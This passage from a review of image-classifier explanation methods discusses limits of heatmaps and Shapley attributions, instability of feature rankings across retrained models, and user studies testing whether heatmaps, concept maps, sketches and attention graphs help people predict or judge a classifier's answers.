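ReLU classifiers have no such limit, because their gradients jump where their linear pieces meet. But the group also shows that a gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the input. A heatmap could therefore come with a statement of how far the image can change before the heatmap stops applying.

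Shapley values are likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. For the unrestricted classes, collecting explanations for more inputs doesn't help a reader who wants certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave images to future work. They note that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the input often have gradients that people find easier to interpret. This fits the idea that simpler behaviour makes explanations more useful, although a map that is easy to read is not necessarily faithful to the network.

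They also stress that, despite their results, explanations can still be good heuristics for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The worst case matters more when the person providing the explanation has a reason to mislead. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which a dishonest provider could manipulate the explanations, so the way explanations typically behave gives an outside auditor little assurance.

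The objection about typical networks is therefore partly right, depending on the question. The breast MRI experiment with attention masking showed that heatmaps of trained networks can contain information about what happens when parts of the image are removed. There is much less evidence that they predict the effect of small changes to the parts.

### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the classifier on pictures chosen to answer it. To find out whether brightening a region by 10% would raise the output, one can brighten it and compare the two outputs. These two runs would be enough to distinguish f from g. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they cut the source tag out of horse photographs and pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

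Showing that no change within a given range would matter takes more runs. Suppose one pixel can vary over a range of 0.05, and the output changes at most as fast as the pixel does. If some value in the range shifts the output by 0.01, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. A random test value therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect. Eleven tests have over a 90% chance, since the probability that they all miss it is at most 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09.

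The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect an effect of this size with over 90% probability. Testing thousands of pixels is infeasible without further assumptions. A heatmap can still help in choosing which regions to test, but the answer then comes from the test.

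### One ranking for many classifiers

Training the same network again with different random starting weights gives a different classifier that may be equally accurate. Someone who wants to know what matters for the task, and not just for one network, might hope for a ranking of the inputs that holds for all of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can have all of these properties:

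- It is faithful, so an input with more credit in a model ranks above an input with less.
- It is stable, so the ranking is the same for every model.
- It is complete, so one input in every pair ranks above the other. This has nothing to do with credits adding up to the output.

Two models are enough for the proof, if one gives input A more credit than input B and the other gives B more. A complete ranking must put one input first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that gives B more credit.

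The main step is to show that such models exist. If two inputs are interchangeable, swapping them throughout the data doesn't change the task. Swapping them in a model where they receive unequal credit therefore produces an equally accurate model with their credits exchanged.

Correlation makes such reversals likely only if the inputs are also similarly important. In a table of 30 measurements from breast tumours, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across retrained tree-based models, where 50% means their order is random. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2%. With neural networks, 87% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When the attribution was repeated on a single fixed network, only 11% of pairs exceeded that rate, so most of the instability came from retraining.

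Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. This gains stability but gives up completeness. For the two size measurements, averages of 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was apparently only one such average.

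### Are neighbouring patches interchangeable?

Neighbouring image patches are strongly correlated, but they are not interchangeable in the sense that the theorem's symmetry argument requires. Swapping two neighbouring patches in every photograph would cut through edges and produce pictures unlike the originals. A vision transformer could adapt to the swap by exchanging two position vectors, but a convolutional network generally could not, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

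The argument works better for mirror-image positions. Mirroring a photograph of an animal usually doesn't change its class, so a mirrored copy of a classifier should be about as accurate as the original. If the original relies more on the left side on average, the copy relies more on the right. This symmetry applies to neighbouring patches only if they lie on opposite sides of the picture's vertical centre line.

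The theorem also concerns an input's average importance across a dataset. A feature such as "perimeter" means the same thing for every tumour, but the patch in row 3, column 5 may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so ranking patch positions by average importance would rarely be of interest.

For a single photograph, the contradiction still arises whenever two equally good classifiers rank its patches differently, even if the patches are uncorrelated. Experiments suggest that such disagreement is common. Kelly and colleagues found little overlap between the sufficient sets of different kinds of network, and Carter and colleagues found that the pixels chosen for one network were of little use to another that differed only in its starting weights.

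Whether this is a problem depends on what the heatmap is for. If one network recognises a bicycle by its front wheel and an equally good one by its rear wheel, the average of their heatmaps gives each wheel half the credit. The average is a reasonable summary of what networks trained on this task tend to use, but it is wrong about both networks. Someone checking the classifier a hospital runs needs the heatmap for that classifier, even if retraining would change it.

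## Do these visualisations help people understand the classifier?

Experiments with people can show whether these visualisations are useful, but they have measured very different things. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Researchers can ask people which of several heatmaps they prefer, or whether they trust the classifier. They can show people only the highlighted region and ask what animal it is, or show them the classifier's answer and ask whether it is correct. In a test called forward simulation, they let people study some explanations and then ask them to predict the classifier's answer for a new picture.

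Of these tasks, only forward simulation requires people to learn the rule about snow. Someone who has learned it will predict "wolf" for a husky in a snowy field. A person who knows dogs can name the animal or notice a wrong answer without learning anything about the classifier, and stating a preference requires no knowledge. Even in forward simulation, people can predict the answers by naming the animal themselves if the classifier is nearly always right, so the test needs many pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

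### Preference and recognition

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, which uses simple geometric shapes as the image parts, with 43 participants and 150 ImageNet photographs. Participants first saw a heatmap next to a picture showing only the highest-ranked region, with the same visible area for every method. They chose the object from four class names or answered "not sure". Then they saw the whole photograph with its correct label and picked the one or two heatmaps they found clearest and most accurate.

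People named the object correctly in 91.7% of trials with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other Shapley-based methods. But they preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%.

Neither result shows what people learned about the classifier. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, but participants name what is in the picture rather than predict the classifier's answer. The preference question measures plausibility, because people who have just read the correct label tend to choose a map that marks the named object.

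In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace the heatmap with a line drawing. For a face, their system locates concepts such as a raised eyebrow, traces lines there, and adjusts the strokes until the drawing matches both the photograph and the predicted label. They showed 176 people photographs, drawings and heatmaps of faces, some for 33 milliseconds, and asked which of six expressions each one conveyed. At 33 milliseconds, people agreed with the classifier more often after seeing the drawing than the photograph. Agreement was lowest for heatmaps shown without the photograph.

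Zhang and colleagues note that this task differs from forward simulation. Some of the agreement also arises because the system steers the strokes towards the predicted label. If the classifier recognised anger from the lighting, the sketch could still show a frown. The researchers accept this limitation and describe the sketches as plausible rationalisations, which depend partly on networks outside the classifier.

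They also interviewed ten people without clinical training, who judged photographs of skin lesions with drawings and heatmaps laid over them. Participants said the sketches helped them check for signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border, but took longer to read than a plain outline. The interviews collected opinions about usefulness and did not measure whether the sketches led to more accurate diagnoses.

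### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

People who use a classifier at work often need to know whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 members of the public. Everyone saw a picture, the answer of a ResNet-34 network and its confidence. Most groups also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small regions that best preserve the class
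- a map of the most conspicuous object, drawn by a separate network that knows nothing about the classifier's decision
- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class

The classifier got a third of the pictures right. Another third were ordinary pictures that it got wrong, and the rest were adversarial pictures, altered slightly to fool it. The table shows how often people correctly judged the classifier's answer.

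| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and the similar pictures worked significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with no aid. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 67%. No group reached that score on dog breeds.

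Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered pictures by how often each kind occurs in practice, and compared them with an automatic rule that accepts any answer above a fixed confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people without an aid 84.8%, and people with maps up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the rule, which scored 81.1%, while people shown similar pictures reached 82.9%.

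On ImageNet, the map of the conspicuous object, which contains no information about the classifier, improved people's decisions about as much as the heatmaps did. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown this map rejected more answers than other participants did, which helps when the classifier is wrong. A map can therefore improve people's decisions without teaching them how the classifier works.

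The study included a test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures 76.7%. These groups are too small to establish the size of the difference. The participants were also experts on the method, whereas a radiologist would be an expert on the pictures. Knowing the subject may partly protect people from bad explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds.

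### Predicting the classifier's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran forward-simulation experiments with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant worked on one task with one kind of map:

1. Study five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each.
2. Predict which of two classes the classifier chose for seven new pictures, without heatmaps.
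3. Repeat both steps twice with other pictures.

If a heatmap revealed the predicted class, people could read off the answer without understanding the classifier. Removing the heatmaps for the test prevents this.

The first task used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily distinguish by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had misclassified. One group in each task saw no maps. Another saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, computed without the classifier, as a check on whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention.

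Without maps, people correctly predicted 62% of the classifier's answers for huskies and wolves, 75% for leaves and 60% for foxes. The usefulness score in the table is a group's average accuracy divided by the accuracy without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
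| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. No map helped with foxes. The ranking of the methods also changed between tasks. The plain gradient ranked near the bottom for huskies and wolves but tied for first for leaves.

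Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights the snow rather than the wolf makes the classifier's rule almost obvious, but one that highlights a fox's ear does not, because both kinds of fox have ears. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps were less useful when the regions were more alike, which fits the explanation, but they compared only three tasks, which also used different classifiers and subjects.

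The unrelated maps lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points in two of the tasks, and Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But with about 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. The later VisionLogic experiment offers some support for their conclusion, since its control maps scored 0.92 for huskies and wolves and 0.93 for foxes. However, Geng and colleagues cite the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues as the source of those maps. If they did use gradients, the maps were related to the classifier.

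### Do recognisable concepts help more?

Geng and colleagues repeated the design with 465 people to test VisionLogic, which highlights regions that switch on the classifier's internal features. They used otters and beavers instead of leaves. They compared VisionLogic with CRAFT and another concept method, ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
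|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation.

The score of 1.10 understates the improvement for otters and beavers. People without explanations were already right 89% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12. With VisionLogic, the error rate fell from 11% to 2%.

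The same problem affects comparisons between experiments. For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM's 1.34 in the earlier study seems better than VisionLogic's 1.25. But people without explanations started at 62% in the earlier study and 68% in the later one. With either method, participants closed about 54% of the gap between that starting point and perfect prediction. The participants and pictures differed, so this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Geng and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM in their study, so VisionLogic has not yet been shown to have an advantage over an ordinary heatmap.

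The fox results count only weakly against the idea that people mainly need to know what the evidence is. All three methods aim to show this, and none of them helped. But people without explanations already predicted 86% of the fox answers in this experiment, compared with 60% in the earlier one, which left much less room for an explanation to help.

### Questions about hidden parts

The class-prediction tasks always use intact pictures, so people can do well without knowing whether the parts depend on each other. Structured attention graphs show how confidence falls as patches disappear from sufficient sets, so testing them requires a different kind of question. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 engineering students two versions of a photograph with different patches hidden and asked which would keep the classifier's confidence in the original class higher. The students answered ten such questions,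 first without an explanation and then with one.

With the graphs, students got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. They got 5.4 with I-GOS, a heatmap method that optimises a mask, and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. Students with graphs were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students with heatmaps were about equally confident in both. The graphs took longer to read.

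The size of this advantage is partly due to the choice of questions. A graph shows the classifier's confidence for some partly hidden pictures, and the questions ask about its confidence for others. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. They may have read much of the answer off the graph without forming a general idea of how the classifier works.

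A second experiment with 40 more students helps separate these effects. One group used the graph without the clicking feature, and the other could click but saw only the sufficient sets in the top row. Both did significantly worse than students with the full version. The group without clicking still did significantly better than students with either heatmap, so the graph's advantage does not depend entirely on clicking. The weaker result for the top row alone suggests that people also need to see what happens when a patch is missing.

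People cannot answer some of these questions from a heatmap. The bicycle classifier that needs both wheels has the same heatmap as the one that accepts either wheel, but the two respond differently when one wheel is hidden.

It is unclear whether people can apply what they learn from a graph to another photograph. An experiment could show them explanations for several photographs of bicycles, then a new photograph without one, and ask how hiding one wheel would affect the classifier's decision. Correct answers would show that they had learned how the parts work together, not just how to read the graph.

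### Do higher test scores mean better understanding?

Researchers usually choose between heatmap methods by their scores on faithfulness tests. Colin and colleagues compared scores on one such test, deletion, with how useful the methods were to people, and found no clear link. If anything, the methods that scored better on deletion were slightly less useful. Simpler maps seemed to help more for images of huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

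Overlap with the labelled object was not a much better predictor of how accurately people judged the classifier's answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested three overlap measures. Their correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. People often judged correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

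Baer and colleagues describe a similar result by Kares and colleagues, who judged three heatmap methods by people's ratings, their performance on tasks and automatic scores. The best method depended on which of these measures they used.

Faithfulness may still matter to people. Heatmap methods differ in grain, size and complexity, and any of these differences could hide a benefit from greater faithfulness. The scores are also imperfect measures of faithfulness.

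Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by varying only how correct the heatmap was. They showed 200 people curves made of 200 points. Each curve contained a peak or a valley 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated classifier answered "A" for the peak and "B" for the valley. The heatmap either marked the peak or valley exactly or was shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. After 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more. They could still see the heatmap, but it did not reveal the answer because peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere.

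| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with exact maps. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% overlap, probably because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

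The averages don't show how much participants differed. With exact maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct maps therefore mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Every group saw a map, so the experiment can't show whether a map with 70% overlap is worse than no map or just doesn't help.

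The percentages should not be applied to photographs. Baer and colleagues chose curves because people can't use what they know about the subject to interpret them. If a highlight falls partly outside a bicycle wheel in a photograph, most viewers will still recognise the wheel and may mentally correct the map. Real heatmaps also have other errors, such as scattering credit over the background or consistently favouring edges.

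The more general result, that the right location is not enough to reveal the rule, probably does apply to images. More than half the participants with exact maps failed to reach 80%, although the rule was simple and they received feedback on 20 examples. The fox experiments suggest the same for far more complicated classifiers.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the curve experiment also rated their own understanding. With exact maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although accuracy in both groups was close to guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were exact (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly little or not at all when they were not. Users' belief that they understand is therefore poor evidence that an explanation works, especially if nobody has checked that the explanation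 is correct.

More trust is not always better, so to interpret a change in trust, one has to know whether the classifier deserves it. In the original LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, before and after seeing explanations. The explanations helped people notice that the classifier relied on the background, so losing trust was sensible. Baer and colleagues cite other studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust, and some in which nonsensical explanations lowered it.

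### Why people read too much into a heatmap

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but viewers have to infer why that part mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ears, one person may conclude that the classifier uses their size and another that it uses their colour. Both explanations fit the map, but they could lead the two people to predict different answers for a fox with small ears.

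People can predict a classifier's answers well and still be wrong about the reason for them. In the curve experiment, 23 of the people who saw exact maps predicted at least 80% of the answers, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, while others may have learned a shortcut that worked on these curves but would fail elsewhere. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting and not the curve underneath.

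A map is especially persuasive when it covers the main object, because a person would look there too. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong. On adversarial pictures of dogs, people who saw a heatmap or similar pictures tended to accept the wrong breed more often than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. The heatmap usually marked a broad area of the dog's body, which is compatible with almost any breed. Viewers could see that the classifier had used the dog, and could easily take this as a sign that it had used the dog correctly.

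Some participants in the interviews about sketches reasoned similarly. One had already decided on an expression, saw that the AI had highlighted the mouth, and concluded, "I should be correct", although a highlighted mouth would fit several expressions. In the skin-lesion interviews, two participants treated features of the display as medical evidence. One mistook uneven shading from a heatmap for variation in the lesion's colour, and the other thought that a lesion might be asymmetrical because a drawing had cut it in half.

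Fel, who worked on the 2021 forward-simulation study, later concluded that heatmaps are good enough to find biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones. In a thesis, Fel considers two remedies. The first is to add information about what the network recognises, as concept methods do. The second is to change the network so that it relies on the same features as people, which would make viewers' reasons more likely to be right. Networks that Fel trained to imitate human explanations also became more accurate. A forward-simulation test would show whether people can predict these networks' answers more easily, or whether the heatmaps only look more convincing.
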